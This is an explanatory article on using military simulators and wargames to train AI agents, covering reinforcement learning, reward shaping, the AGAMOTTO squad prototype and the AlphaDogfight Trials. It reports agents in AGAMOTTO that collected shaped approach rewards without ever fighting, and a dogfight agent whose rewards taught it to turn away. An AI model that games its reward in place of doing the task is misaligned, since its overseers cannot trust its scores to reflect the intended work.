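# Military simulators and wargames as training environments for AI: capabilities, risks and control

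## What military simulators are and how an AI agent learns in one

A military simulator is software that models forces, equipment and terrain and computes what happens when the forces act. Armed forces use simulators to train people, test plans and compare weapons before buying them. In a wargame, players make military or political decisions, and rules, umpires or a simulator decide the outcome. Armed forces developed both for people, but the software can also train AI agents (programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it) because it supplies an artificial world, opponents and a score.

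The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) defines a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something, and a simulation as a method for implementing a model over time. For example, a table of a tank gun's chance of hitting at each range is a model. It becomes part of a simulation when a program moves two tank companies across a valley minute by minute and looks up the table whenever a tank fires.

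### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

In a glossary from 2011, DoD sorted simulations by who and what in them is real.

In live simulation, real people operate real equipment. When a squad of the Vermont National Guard practises an assault on a mountainside in January, the soldiers, rifles and cold are real, and the exercise is a simulation only because there is no real enemy. In virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, as a pilot does in a flight simulator. In constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated equipment. Real people give the orders, such as telling a unit to move and attack, but the computer works out how fast the unit moves, how the fight goes and what damage each side takes.

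Armies combine these. The U.S. Army's *Training Fact Sheet* (2023) uses rifle shooting as an example. A sergeant teaches soldiers to hold the weapon steady, moves them to a trainer with simulated targets, and then takes them to a real range to qualify. Live training needs the most resources and usually involves units no larger than a battalion, a force of several hundred soldiers, though the Army's combat training centres can take a brigade. Larger headquarters mostly practise in constructive simulations. The staff works in its own command post and sends orders over its usual systems. A cell of operators carries out the orders with simulated units, and the staff receives reports of damage.

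Constructive simulation matters most for AI because it already contains simulated troops who need orders, and nobody has to sit in a cockpit while it runs. A program that replaces the operators and the staff is commanding simulated forces.

The scheme also omits one combination of people and equipment. Each can be real or simulated, but DoD has no name for simulated people operating real equipment. That hardly mattered for decades, but an AI agent that learned to fly in a simulator and then flies an actual aircraft belongs in this category. Simulators and real equipment may become less separate anyway. *Army Moving Toward 'Embedded Training' to Blend Live, Simulated Exercises* (Magnuson, 2026), written from a London event, reports that the US Army wants to put its simulators inside the vehicles and systems that soldiers use. Amit Kapadia, the chief engineer it quotes, spoke of blending operations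 and training.

### How a wargame differs from a simulator

DoD's glossary confusingly treats "war game" and "constructive simulation" as synonyms, though many wargames involve no computer. *25 Years of Wargaming at ICT* (Hill, 2025) traces the practice from Roman sand tables to *Kriegsspiel*, a nineteenth-century board game that introduced probability and modelled terrain. Hill directs the Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT), a University of Southern California laboratory that works for the US Army. The defining feature of a wargame, unlike a piece of ballistics software, is that somebody has to make decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence describes wargames as "structured but intellectually liberating safe-to-fail environments".

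Wargames can still use simulators for some tasks. According to an article from CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, the US Air Force Research Laboratory set out in 2015 to use modelling and simulation at every stage of its wargames: scenario preparation, play, adjudication (ruling on what each move achieved) and the analysis afterwards. The players stayed human. AI can therefore be used in a wargame either to compute outcomes or to play, and the second use is the one that produces an agent.

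One practical reason to want artificial players is that wargames with human players are expensive and hard to staff. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, by Benjamin Jensen and two co-authors, puts the cost of a typical US government analytical wargame at between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars. It also says that senior officials rarely have a day to spare and that Russian or Chinese players with government connections are even harder to find. CSIS is a Washington think tank, and one of the co-authors works for Scale AI, which does business with the federal government, so the paper's enthusiasm for using AI should be treated with some caution, though its point about scarce players seems sound.

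### Computer-controlled forces from SIMNET to TacAir-Soar

Before the 1980s, developers built each simulator as a stand-alone system for one platform, for example to teach a pilot the instruments, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. But Jack Thorpe, an Air Force officer at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, thought simulation could teach large groups to fight together, a skill that is hard to practise in peacetime. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Planet Simnet* similarly argued in 1989 that neither field exercises nor instruction on individual weapon simulators could reproduce the whole of tactical warfare.

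DARPA's SIMNET was a network of simulators in which crews in separate machines shared one simulated battlefield. It began in 1983 as a gunnery trainer for tank teams, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's 1995 report *Distributed Interactive Simulation of Combat*. The designers wanted the simulators to cost a hundredth as much as existing ones, and DARPA and the Army later linked 260 of them at 11 sites in the United States and Europe.

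SIMNET's trainees needed an enemy to fight, but putting a human crew in every enemy tank would have doubled the cost. Its developers therefore wrote semi-automated forces, which are simulated vehicles that carry out some actions by themselves while a human controller, who is not one of the trainees, directs the rest. This let one controller run many vehicles. The US Army built several such systems and in the 2000s introduced OneSAF (One Semi-Automated Forces) to replace the main ones. In all of them, the automated part follows rules written by people. An agent that follows such rules and does not learn is called a scripted agent.

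*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes TacAir-Soar, an advanced scripted system whose rules let it fly most of the missions the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. It broke a mission into goals and sub-goals, tracked the situation around it, communicated with human controllers and other simulated aircraft, and accepted new orders in flight. In the 1997 Synthetic Theater of War exercise (STOW 97), it flew every US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break.

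That is impressive for its scale but weaker evidence of skill, because the aim was believable, humanlike behaviour rather than victory. Trainers had good reason to choose that aim, since human pilots learn to spot an automated opponent, find the manoeuvre it handles badly and use it every time. They then end up practising against a quirk of the software. A good artificial enemy would fly enough like a person that this trick no longer works.

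Rules turned out to be expensive, because somebody has to interview experts, write the rules and rewrite them when tactics change. Hill says the synthetic characters in military simulations have often been minimally intelligent and unable to adapt from experience, and that even these cost a lot and take time to develop. His institute now trains characters for its Army sponsors by combining multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at once in the same simulated world, with language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. Hill has a stake in the newer method, but his account of the older one fits the problems its builders were trying to overcome in the 1990s.

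### How an agent learns: one unit and one town

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward, which is a number.

A simple example is a game on a map of hexagons, like those in hobby wargames. One unit starts two hexes from a town by road and three through a wood. It moves one hex a turn, the game lasts three turns, and the unit earns 10 points at the end of each turn in which it holds the town.

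The agent is the program that moves the unit. Each turn it observes the unit's position and whatever else the simulator reveals, then picks an action, which is either to enter a neighbouring hex or to stay put. The points are the reward. The policy is the rule the agent learns for choosing an action based on what it observes. Here it could be a table of the probability of each action in each hex, with all actions equally likely at the start.

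The agent needs a way to compare whole games, because a move that earns nothing now may pay later. The usual yardstick is the discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward in the first turn, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much a point next turn is worth compared with a point now. Say γ is 0.9. By road the unit reaches the town in the second turn, so the rewards are 0, 10 and 10:

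G = 0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 10 = 17.1

If it goes through the wood, it arrives in the third turn. The rewards are then 0, 0 and 10, so G = 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the road looks twice as good.

If there is an enemy gun beside the road, it destroys a unit that goes that way in six games out of ten. The destroyed unit never reaches the town and scores nothing, so the average score for the road falls to 0.4 × 17.1 = 6.84, which is less than the wood's 8.1.

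Nobody tells the agent about the gun. At first it moves at random, and most games end with no points. After each batch of games, the training program makes the moves that led to a higher-than-usual total slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. Over many games, the agent becomes more likely to head for the wood. In a sense it has learned to avoid an ambush, though it holds only a table of probabilities that scored well.

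The result depends heavily on numbers that people entered. If the simulator destroyed the unit in only half the games, the road would average 8.55 and the agent would learn to take it. The agent switches to the road once the loss rate falls below about 53 per cent, so an error of a few percentage points in one hit probability can reverse the tactic. Changing the discount factor can also reverse it. With γ at 0.5 and the unit again destroyed on the road in six games out of ten, the road averages 3.0 and the wood 2.5, so the agent takes the road and usually loses the unit. Setting γ to 0.5 in this game therefore means accepting heavier losses, which the engineer who sets it may not realise. The score also gives no value to the unit's survival, which any human commander would count.

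Real simulators present far too many situations to list in a table, so the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called model weights. Training adjusts the weights, and anyone who has them can run the agent. A person can read TacAir-Soar's rules to find out why it turned left, but can't find this out by reading a neural network's weights. An agent that learns only from points also won't necessarily fight as a Russian or Chinese officer would, so the method that produces a stronger opponent may produce one that is less useful for teaching people about a given enemy.

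### The concern, and what "dual use" means

An army buys a simulator to train its people. But if someone trains an AI agent in it, the army, or whoever else has the software, may end up with a program that fights well, can be copied almost for free and may work outside the simulator.

A trained AI agent is a file, so it can be copied, and every copy is as capable as the original. Training the agent may be expensive, but it only has to be done once, whereas each new fighter pilot takes years to train. Each copy still needs a computer to run on and an aircraft, drone or network to act through, so deploying more agents still costs money.

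How well such agents fight varies by field, but the most important question is whether their skills work outside the simulator. An agent learns the simulator's world, including its hit probabilities, and the hexagon game shows that even a small error can teach the agent the wrong lesson. If the skills don't carry over, the army has gained better practice opponents and little else. If they do, the simulator is part of how weapons are made, and it matters much more who may have a copy. Governments already control access to some simulators. The US Air Force, for example, restricts the distribution of AFSIM, its standard combat simulator.

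Much of the rest is dual use, the term in export-control law for things with both civilian and military uses. A flight model can serve an airline or an air force. Reinforcement learning is also dual use, since the procedure that moves the unit through the wood could also route a delivery van.

A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military uses. Writers on AI often stretch the term to cover anything that could do good or harm, which is a separate question. Military use can be harmless, as when pilots practise against an artificial opponent. An agent that finds weak points in computer networks is dual use because a bank and an army can both use it to check their own defences. If a criminal uses it to attack a hospital, that use is harmful but civilian.

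## Turning a simulator into a training environment

A simulator built for soldiers usually can't train an agent without changes. It needs a person at a screen, runs at a speed that person can follow, and gives no running score. Engineers have to add a way for a program to read the situation and give orders, make the simulator run fast and restart automatically, and supply a reward and an opponent.

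Realism can even hinder AI training. Search (2025), a US Air Force test pilot, argues in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that simulators are good at giving people a realistic experience, but that much of the realism, such as the cockpit layout or the sense of motion, may be irrelevant to a machine. He would rather have a simulator that researchers can change quickly. The big defence firms own powerful simulators, but distribution restrictions prevent most research teams from using them, and even teams with access can need a lot of time and expertise to modify them.

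His alternative, Tunnel, has three files and fewer than 300 lines of code. An agent flies a simulated F-16 down a corridor about 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide, and hitting a wall ends the attempt. The aircraft responds like a fighter, although the corridor looks nothing like a battlefield. Working alone, Search took less than a week to turn Tunnel into a task in which the agent flies past missile sites without GPS and with an out-of-date map of the enemy.

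That is good evidence that Tunnel is easy to change, but much weaker evidence that it trains good agents. Search's reinforcement learning agents reached the end of the corridor only some of the time, while an agent that copied an existing autopilot got there reliably. Still, researchers can find out in a week that a method doesn't work, rather than after months in a larger simulator.

### What the agent observes and what it can do

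Many environments use the same interface, Gymnasium, a free Python library that began as OpenAI Gym. It has two main commands. "Reset" starts a new episode (one complete game) and returns the first observation. "Step" takes the agent's action, advances the simulator, and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the episode is over. A learning algorithm that uses these commands can work with any simulator that supports them.

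Most military simulators were not designed for training AI. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes how developers had to add a Gym interface to one such simulator, OpSim. For *Are We Machine Learning Yet?*, van Oijen and Toubman (2021) checked the websites of nine packages that generate simulated forces. None of the websites mentioned machine learning, though eight of the packages had some interface through which a customer could probably add it. Norway's defence research establishment built its own connection, which Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023) describe in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*. It combines Gymnasium with the protocols that military simulators use to exchange data.

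Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Joint Conflict and Tactical Simulation (JCATS) models land, air and sea forces. According to *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation*, a documentation page for Abmarl, a library that connects simulations to learning algorithms, JCATS had two modes, and neither suited training an agent. In interactive mode, a user can give orders at any time, but the program deliberately slows down so that the user can keep up. In batch mode, it runs at full speed but follows plans written beforehand, so an agent can't react to events. The engineers therefore wrote a client that lets a Python program read the state of the simulation, give an order and let 50 simulated seconds pass before the next one.

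The engineers also had to decide what the agent should observe. Its task was to move one infantry unit through a maze of buildings and fences to a waypoint. They tested designs on a 20-by-20 grid that stood in for JCATS and produced data 300 times faster. An agent that could observe its surroundings learned the grid in one minute. An agent that knew only its own position needed 30 minutes and 2.5 million steps. Removing the penalty for invalid moves, such as walking into a barrier, cut this to two minutes and 300,000 steps. They used this last design in JCATS because a unit's position is easy to extract from the simulator, unlike its surroundings.

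Designers must also choose which actions to leave to the agent. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open environment for air combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight with radar and long-range missiles. At each decision, the agent picks one of 15 heading changes, one of 15 altitude changes and one of 9 speed changes, and decides whether to fire, which makes 4,050 possible combinations. A conventional flight controller moves the control surfaces, so the agent can learn tactics without first learning to fly. The agent does not learn to choose targets, because the simulator picks both the target and the missile.

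This division also makes a policy easier to move between aircraft. A policy trained only on the F-16 won 45.5 per cent of its fights in four other aircraft types when each type had its own controller, and 13.2 per cent when they all used the F-16's controller. Sun and Tan could recover only the aggregate results of that experiment, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the gap is large.

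### Speed, copies and restarts

BVR Sim runs without graphics during training. On a desktop processor, it simulates 104 seconds of one-against-one combat per real second. With ten aircraft a side, it simulates about 22, though this figure varied widely between runs. Van Oijen and Toubman found that some other simulators became inaccurate when they ran faster than real time, and that others could not speed up or could not switch off their 3D graphics. Inaccuracy is the worse problem, for the reason the hexagon game showed.

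Rewriting the simulator can bring much larger speed gains. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a new simulator for a strategy game that ran about 78 times faster than the old one on the same processor, and much faster still on a graphics chip running many games in parallel. But Generals.io has simple rules, and rewriting a combat simulator with decades of code would be a much bigger job.

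The other way to get more experience is to run more copies of the simulator. The Livermore team ran 64 copies of JCATS on each of four machines, 256 in all, while a fifth machine collected the results, adjusted the policy and sent back the new weights. In ten days this produced 136 million training steps without a fault, or about 215 years of simulated time at 50 simulated seconds a step. Each copy ran at about 31 times real speed, for a combined rate of nearly 8,000 times.

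After one hour the unit was heading in roughly the right direction, and after ten days it could get through the maze. This is a modest military result, because there was no enemy and ordinary route-planning software could have found the path. But it shows that a simulator built for human users can supply this much experience once someone writes the right client.

Few teams can spend ten days on every idea, so it makes sense to begin with a crude simulation. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (2024) describes agents that trained in a simple simulation, then moved to a more realistic one and finally to a real setting. The simplest agent completed 1,000 episodes in the first simulation in a minute or two. Search recommends the same order for Tunnel: comparing hundreds of combinations with little compute, then moving the best to a more realistic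 simulator.

Training requires a simulator that can restart without human help. Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, advises developers to limit the number of steps in an episode so that a stuck agent starts again. Van Oijen and Toubman's air combat environment can start a new scenario when the agent has nothing more to learn from the current one, for example once an aircraft has run out of missiles. The starting conditions should also vary, or the agent may just memorise one fight. BVR Sim can change the aircraft types at each restart.

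### Reward shaping

If a squad learning to attack is rewarded only for winning, and it starts by moving at random, it may never win. Every episode then scores zero, and the squad has nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add small intermediate rewards, which is called reward shaping. In BVR Sim, the reward is a weighted sum of terms for the final win or loss and for things such as tracking the enemy, gaining height, evading missiles and surviving.

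The danger is that the agent learns to collect the small rewards and neglects the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every situation s a value Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves from s to the next situation s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Extra rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. Any other form may change it, and the designer would need to know more about the task to rule that out. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting, which is that the extra rewards must sum to zero over any trip that ends where it began.

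If the potential is minus the distance to the enemy in kilometres and there is no discounting, a squad that closes from two kilometres to one earns one point, whether it takes ten decisions or a thousand. It loses that point if it walks back.

Engineers often ignore the rule and still succeed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping without this guarantee. Without it, the designer has to check what other behavior the rewards encourage.

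### AGAMOTTO: high scores without a fight

This check matters for *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), a prototype published by the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. It is meant to help small-unit leaders, who may have only a few hours to turn an order into a plan. The leader marks the units and a route in the Tactical Assault Kit, map software that US forces already use. AGAMOTTO rebuilds the scene in RIDE, a simulator that works with the Unity engine, and either plays the plan through or has an agent search for a better course of action. Corbett allowed six hours for an answer.

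Playing through the plan worked, at least for one squad on a set route. For the search, he put two squads of about ten soldiers each, armed with small arms, into a model of Razish, a mock village at the National Training Center in California. The agent's squad had to destroy the other. The agent observed only its own coordinates and those of its objective. The simulation ran at 50 times normal speed on a $4,000 to $5,000 desktop computer with one consumer graphics card.

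The rewards were as follows:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (episode ends) | +5 |
| Own squad destroyed (episode ends) | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each of its own soldiers killed | −0.50 |
| Decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Time runs out after 5,000 steps | 0 |

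Corbett trained a baseline and four variants, each with one change. The first had no curiosity bonus, which is a small extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The second had a lower learning rate, so each update changed the policy less. The third learned from shorter stretches of play, and the fourth did not use what Corbett calls squad rewards. His description of the fourth variant is ambiguous, but it seems to have removed the points for individual casualties and kept the 5 points for destroying a squad.

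| Variant | Average reward | Training time (minutes) | Enemy killed per episode | Own losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 229 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 209 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shorter stretches | 8.66 | 212 | 0 | 0 |
| No squad rewards | 2.04 | 211 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

All five finished within the six hours, but none learned to carry out the mission, and the three highest-scoring agents killed nobody.

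The reward table suggests how this can happen, though this explanation is inferred from the arithmetic and is not Corbett's. If the agent makes one decision per step, a squad that keeps getting closer for a whole episode earns 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 points. Destroying ten soldiers earns 10 × 0.45 + 5 = 9.5 points and ends the episode, which stops the approach rewards. Losing the whole squad subtracts 10 points. Ignoring approach rewards, a squad would have to win about 91 per cent of its fights, and lose no soldiers in those wins, to match the 7.75 points that the baseline earned without fighting.

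The assumption of one decision per step needs checking. The forum thread *What are steps exactly* explains that the limit on an agent's steps in Unity's learning toolkit counts engine updates, while the agent may make a decision only every five updates, for example. At that rate, an agent could earn at most 2 points for approaching, and without kills it could never have reached 7.75. The reported scores therefore fit one decision per step much better. They also imply at least 3,875 approach rewards per episode in the baseline. Stepping back and forth would earn only 0.0012 points per pair of moves, or 3 points over an episode, so the squad must have spent most of its time getting closer.

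The training algorithm used a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, so 9.5 points earned 1,000 decisions from now are worth about 0.0004 today, less than a single approach reward. An agent far from the enemy therefore has almost no incentive to fight. Close to the enemy, all future approach rewards together are worth at most 0.2, so attacking should be the better choice once the squad wins slightly more than half its fights. The rewards explain the high scores well, but they don't fully explain why an agent that got close would still not attack.

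Corbett offers a possible explanation. He thinks the agents settled too early on a local optimum, a policy that gets worse with any small change even though a very different policy would score higher. In a large area, an agent that starts by moving randomly may find the approach rewards long before it wins a fight, and then have little incentive to explore further.

The variant without squad rewards did kill, averaging about one enemy killed and half a loss per episode. These figures probably count soldiers, because losing a whole squad would cost 10 points, and the variant with the lower learning rate could not then have had a positive score. One possible reason for the kills is that a one-for-one exchange of casualties costs 0.05 points in the full reward table, and this variant removed that small deterrent. Corbett gives one figure per variant and no spread, so the result could also be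 chance. Either way, selecting the agent with the highest score would have meant selecting one that never killed anyone.

Something similar happened in the US Army's OneSAF. Kelly, Pevey and Roach, in *Reinforcement learning for autonomous and novel behavior in OneSAF*, gave an agent the goal of killing an enemy and occupying a town. The agent soon learned to move well but rarely fired promptly. They attribute this to the feedback, which came at every step for movement but late and seldom for shooting. They were pleased that the agent sometimes hid until the enemy stopped patrolling and then fired, though they admit that its poor shooting was part of the reason.

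### Learning from the leader's plan

As a remedy, Corbett proposes starting with the leader's own plan, which may not be the best but is surely better than random movement. Training an agent on examples of how someone else did the task is called learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning.

He considers two methods. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a second network to distinguish the leader's moves from the agent's, and rewards the agent when that network mistakes its moves for the leader's. The agent learns to act like the leader, but its training doesn't directly use the mission's rewards, so it isn't specifically trained to improve on the plan.

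Corbett prefers advantage-weighted actor-critic, which also uses the rewards. It estimates each recorded action's advantage A, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would usually achieve in that situation. It copies the action with weight exp(A/λ), where λ sets how strongly the method favours better actions. With λ at 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one, and one with an advantage of −1 counts about 0.4 times as much. The agent can start near the leader's plan and move away from it where something else scores better.

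Corbett had tested neither method. Search's results with Tunnel are somewhat encouraging, since copying an autopilot worked where reinforcement learning didn't. But an agent that copied a simpler controller failed, even though the controller flew the corridor reliably, so copying a good demonstration doesn't guarantee success. The second method would also use the mission's rewards to score actions. If these still rewarded the squad for slowly getting closer, the agent could begin with a sensible attack and then learn to go back to walking, so it would be wise to fix the rewards first.

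### Choosing opponents

The easiest opponent to provide is a scripted agent. BVR Sim includes several, from one that flies straight ahead to aggressive and stand-off types. Each behaves the same way every time, which makes results easy to compare, but an agent can learn to beat one script and little else. *AgilePE* (2026), which trains drones to chase and evade each other, states that fixed or scripted opponents typically produce brittle behaviour that fails against new tactics.

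In self-play, the agent fights versions of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which one side's policy stays frozen while the other adapts to it, and then they swap. An agent trained this way can adapt too closely to its current opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones, so developers keep a pool of past versions and pick the harder ones more often. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) starts its pool with a rule-based expert pilot, so the agent trains against both scripted opponents and versions of itself.

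An agent's self-play win rate can also hide a failure. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), a study of a simple competitive game, an agent's win rate against random opponents rose and then collapsed, but its self-play win rate did not reflect the collapse. Replacing the opponent with a random player in 20 per cent of episodes prevented this. An agent that has only met competent opponents may be unable to handle random play. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that drones sometimes crashed when their opponent hovered or flew erratically.

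People are harder to predict than software opponents, and they are the opponents an armed force cares about most. DefenseScoop's *Air Force aiming to turbocharge wargaming with AI* (2025) reports that the US Air Force wants agents that can face individual players, teams and other agents in simulations running at up to 10,000 times real time. No human player could keep up with even a small fraction of that speed, or play through the 215 simulated years of the JCATS run. People are therefore more useful for demonstrations and for testing agents already trained against software.

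Realism still matters, because an agent can learn only about what the simulator contains. Squads in AGAMOTTO can't learn to take cover inside buildings, since its version of RIDE doesn't allow it. But AGAMOTTO's agents didn't learn to carry out the attack even though it had a detailed model of a real place. To be useful for training, a simulator also has to run fast, reward what the commander wants, and offer opponents that fight in different ways. An armed force that already has a very realistic simulator may still have to add most of these features.

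## Air combat agents, from simulated dogfights to a real F-16

Unlike AGAMOTTO's squads, which never learned to attack, air combat agents have learned to fight well enough to beat experienced pilots in a simulator, and some have since flown a real fighter jet.

ALPHA, an early air combat agent, began as an attempt to improve the computer-controlled opponents in the simulator AFSIM. The US Air Force Research Laboratory funded Psibernetix, a three-man company in Ohio, to develop it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL-Funded AI Beats Fighter Pilots in Simulated Dogfights*, twelve fighter pilots flew simulated battles with and against ALPHA. It won many of the fights even though its aircraft were 200 knots slower than the pilots', could turn only gently, carried shorter-range missiles and had no radar aircraft to warn them.

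ALPHA used fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) gives the example of a rule that makes an aircraft jink (swerve suddenly) if an enemy is in pursuit and close. If "in pursuit" is true to a degree of 0.9 and "close" to a degree of 0.6, the whole condition takes the lower value, 0.6. The aircraft jinks if that value is above a set threshold. Rules like this need little computing power, and ALPHA ran on a $35 Raspberry Pi.

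The magazine doesn't give the number of fights or the share that ALPHA won, so it's hard to know how reliably ALPHA beat the pilots. Nick Ernest, who ran Psibernetix, also cautioned that "this is not reality."

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 DARPA chose eight teams for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between agents flying simulated F-16s. The trials were a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme meant to make pilots trust AI enough to let it fly the aircraft while they manage the wider battle. The teams ranged from Lockheed Martin to Heron Systems, which had about 30 employees. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation, wrote practice opponents and evaluated the entries, as its article *AlphaDogfight Trials* describes.

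Dogfighting, or fighting within sight of the enemy, is a fairly self-contained skill that pilots learn before more complicated missions. In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Tim Grayson, a DARPA office director, called it "a closed-world problem" that an algorithm can learn well. He thought machines were still a long way from managing a battle.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules that Lockheed's agent fought under. JSBSim, an open-source flight model, simulated the F-16. An agent could move the stick, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. It won if the opponent's health fell to zero or the opponent flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

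The gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide that extended from its nose. The damage per second depended only on the distance d in feet:

D = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

At 1,000 feet this gives 0.8 damage per second, and at 2,500 feet it gives 0.2. If an aircraft starts with a health of 1, which would fit the scale of the formula, destroying it takes 1.25 seconds of steady aim at 1,000 feet and 5 seconds at 2,500. Steady aim is hard because the cone is about 35 feet across at 1,000 feet, roughly the wingspan of an F-16.

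These rules make flying straight at the enemy very attractive. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at a combined speed of v feet per second. The damage rate rises evenly from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet, so it averages 0.5 over the 2,500 feet between them. The pass through that zone takes 2,500/v seconds, so an aircraft with perfect aim does this much damage:

0.5 × 2,500/v = 1,250/v

If each aircraft flies at about 370 knots, v is 1,250 feet per second and the damage is 1. A single two-second pass can therefore destroy an undamaged opponent. The opponent can do the same, so the aircraft that keeps the other in its cone a fraction of a second longer wins.

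### Lockheed's agent: three specialists and a selector

Pope and colleagues trained three policies, each with its own rewards, and then a fourth, the selector, to choose which of the three should fly.

The control-zone policy tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. The other two were shooters that attacked from any direction, including head-on. The aggressive shooter received more reward for hits at close range, while the conservative one received the same reward for hits across most of the gun's range and tried to avoid being hit from any distance.

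All of them trained with soft actor-critic, a method that rewards an agent for keeping its options open. At each step it maximises:

r + αH

Here r is the ordinary reward, H is the entropy of the policy, and α sets the weight given to entropy. Entropy is higher when the policy spreads its choices over more actions, so if two manoeuvres look equally good, the agent does better by sometimes trying each than by always picking one. This should make it less likely to settle early on a poor habit, the problem Corbett suspected in AGAMOTTO.

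The contest itself gave points only for damage, which a beginner almost never does, so the team shaped the rewards with advice from fighter pilots. For example, the shooters lost points according to θ, the angle in degrees between their nose and the opponent:

−(θ/180)^(4/9)

The exponent makes the last few degrees count most. Improving the aim from 90 degrees to 81 adds about 0.03, while improving it from 10 to 1 adds about 0.18.

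The selector chose a specialist ten times a second, and the specialists acted 50 times a second. Both had a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, so a reward ten seconds away kept 37 per cent of its value for the selector, which made 100 decisions in that time, but only 0.7 per cent for a specialist, which made 500. A likely benefit, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that the specialists could concentrate on the next second or two while the selector looked further ahead.

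The agents first trained against easy scripted opponents. Once they won more than half their fights, the team added earlier versions of the agent and imitations of rival teams' agents, and scheduled more fights against the opponents that were hardest to beat. Training took up to a month for a specialist and up to a week for the selector.

To choose its entry, Lockheed's team ran each version of the agent through 300 fights against three opponents it had built. The first version won 157 and lost 105, while the submitted version won 191 and lost 57. This is clear progress, but the tests didn't include opponents built by anyone else.

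At the final event in August 2020, the agents spent a day fighting the laboratory's opponents and a day fighting each other. The best four then met in a knockout, with 20 fights in each round. Heron's agent beat Lockheed's in the final.

Pope and colleagues report that their agent usually died in the first head-on exchange, which often left the winner almost dead too. When it survived the exchange, it generally gained the better position. It also seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet. They suspect this was because they had multiplied every aircraft's health by ten during training to give the agents more practice at shooting, which may have taught the agent to favor a good position later over immediate damage.

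Their reward formulas may be another cause. The reward for a hit shrank at short range, to about 2 per cent of its usual size at 800 feet, while the penalty for being hit remained at full size. Under the contest's rules, though, the gun did more damage at closer range, and by the formula for a head-on pass, the last 300 feet contain 23 per cent of the available damage. The rewards therefore gave an agent a strong incentive to turn away when its opponent was most vulnerable. This is the danger of reward shaping that Ng and colleagues described, and a small difference in damage decided most of the contest's fights.

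### Heron's agent and the human pilot

Heron's agent, Falco, had simpler rewards, based mainly on its angle and distance to the target. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, said the team had begun with soft actor-critic too, but progress stalled. The team then switched to proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can change the policy, and restarted training. Darcey blamed soft actor-critic for the stall, though by the time of the switch the team had also learned a lot about what worked.

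Falco trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Nobody told it to attack head-on. According to Darcey, the agents became so good at ordinary manoeuvres that many fights ended in draws, and the agents that won more often had found the head-on shot. Heron kept the winning agents, so the tactic spread.

Falco also moved the controls only about ten times a second, though the rules allowed 50. Benjamin Bell, its lead developer, said in a live question-and-answer session that this made its flying smoother than its competitors' and forced it to commit to a path that would keep the opponent in the cone (Aviation Today, 2020). According to Aviation Week, he also said that Falco won many of its fights with Lockheed's agent in the fractions of a second when only Falco was on target.

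After the final, Falco won all five fights against an Air Force pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Weapons School's instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, according to Pope and colleagues, though this got much less attention. So the result didn't depend on one company's method.

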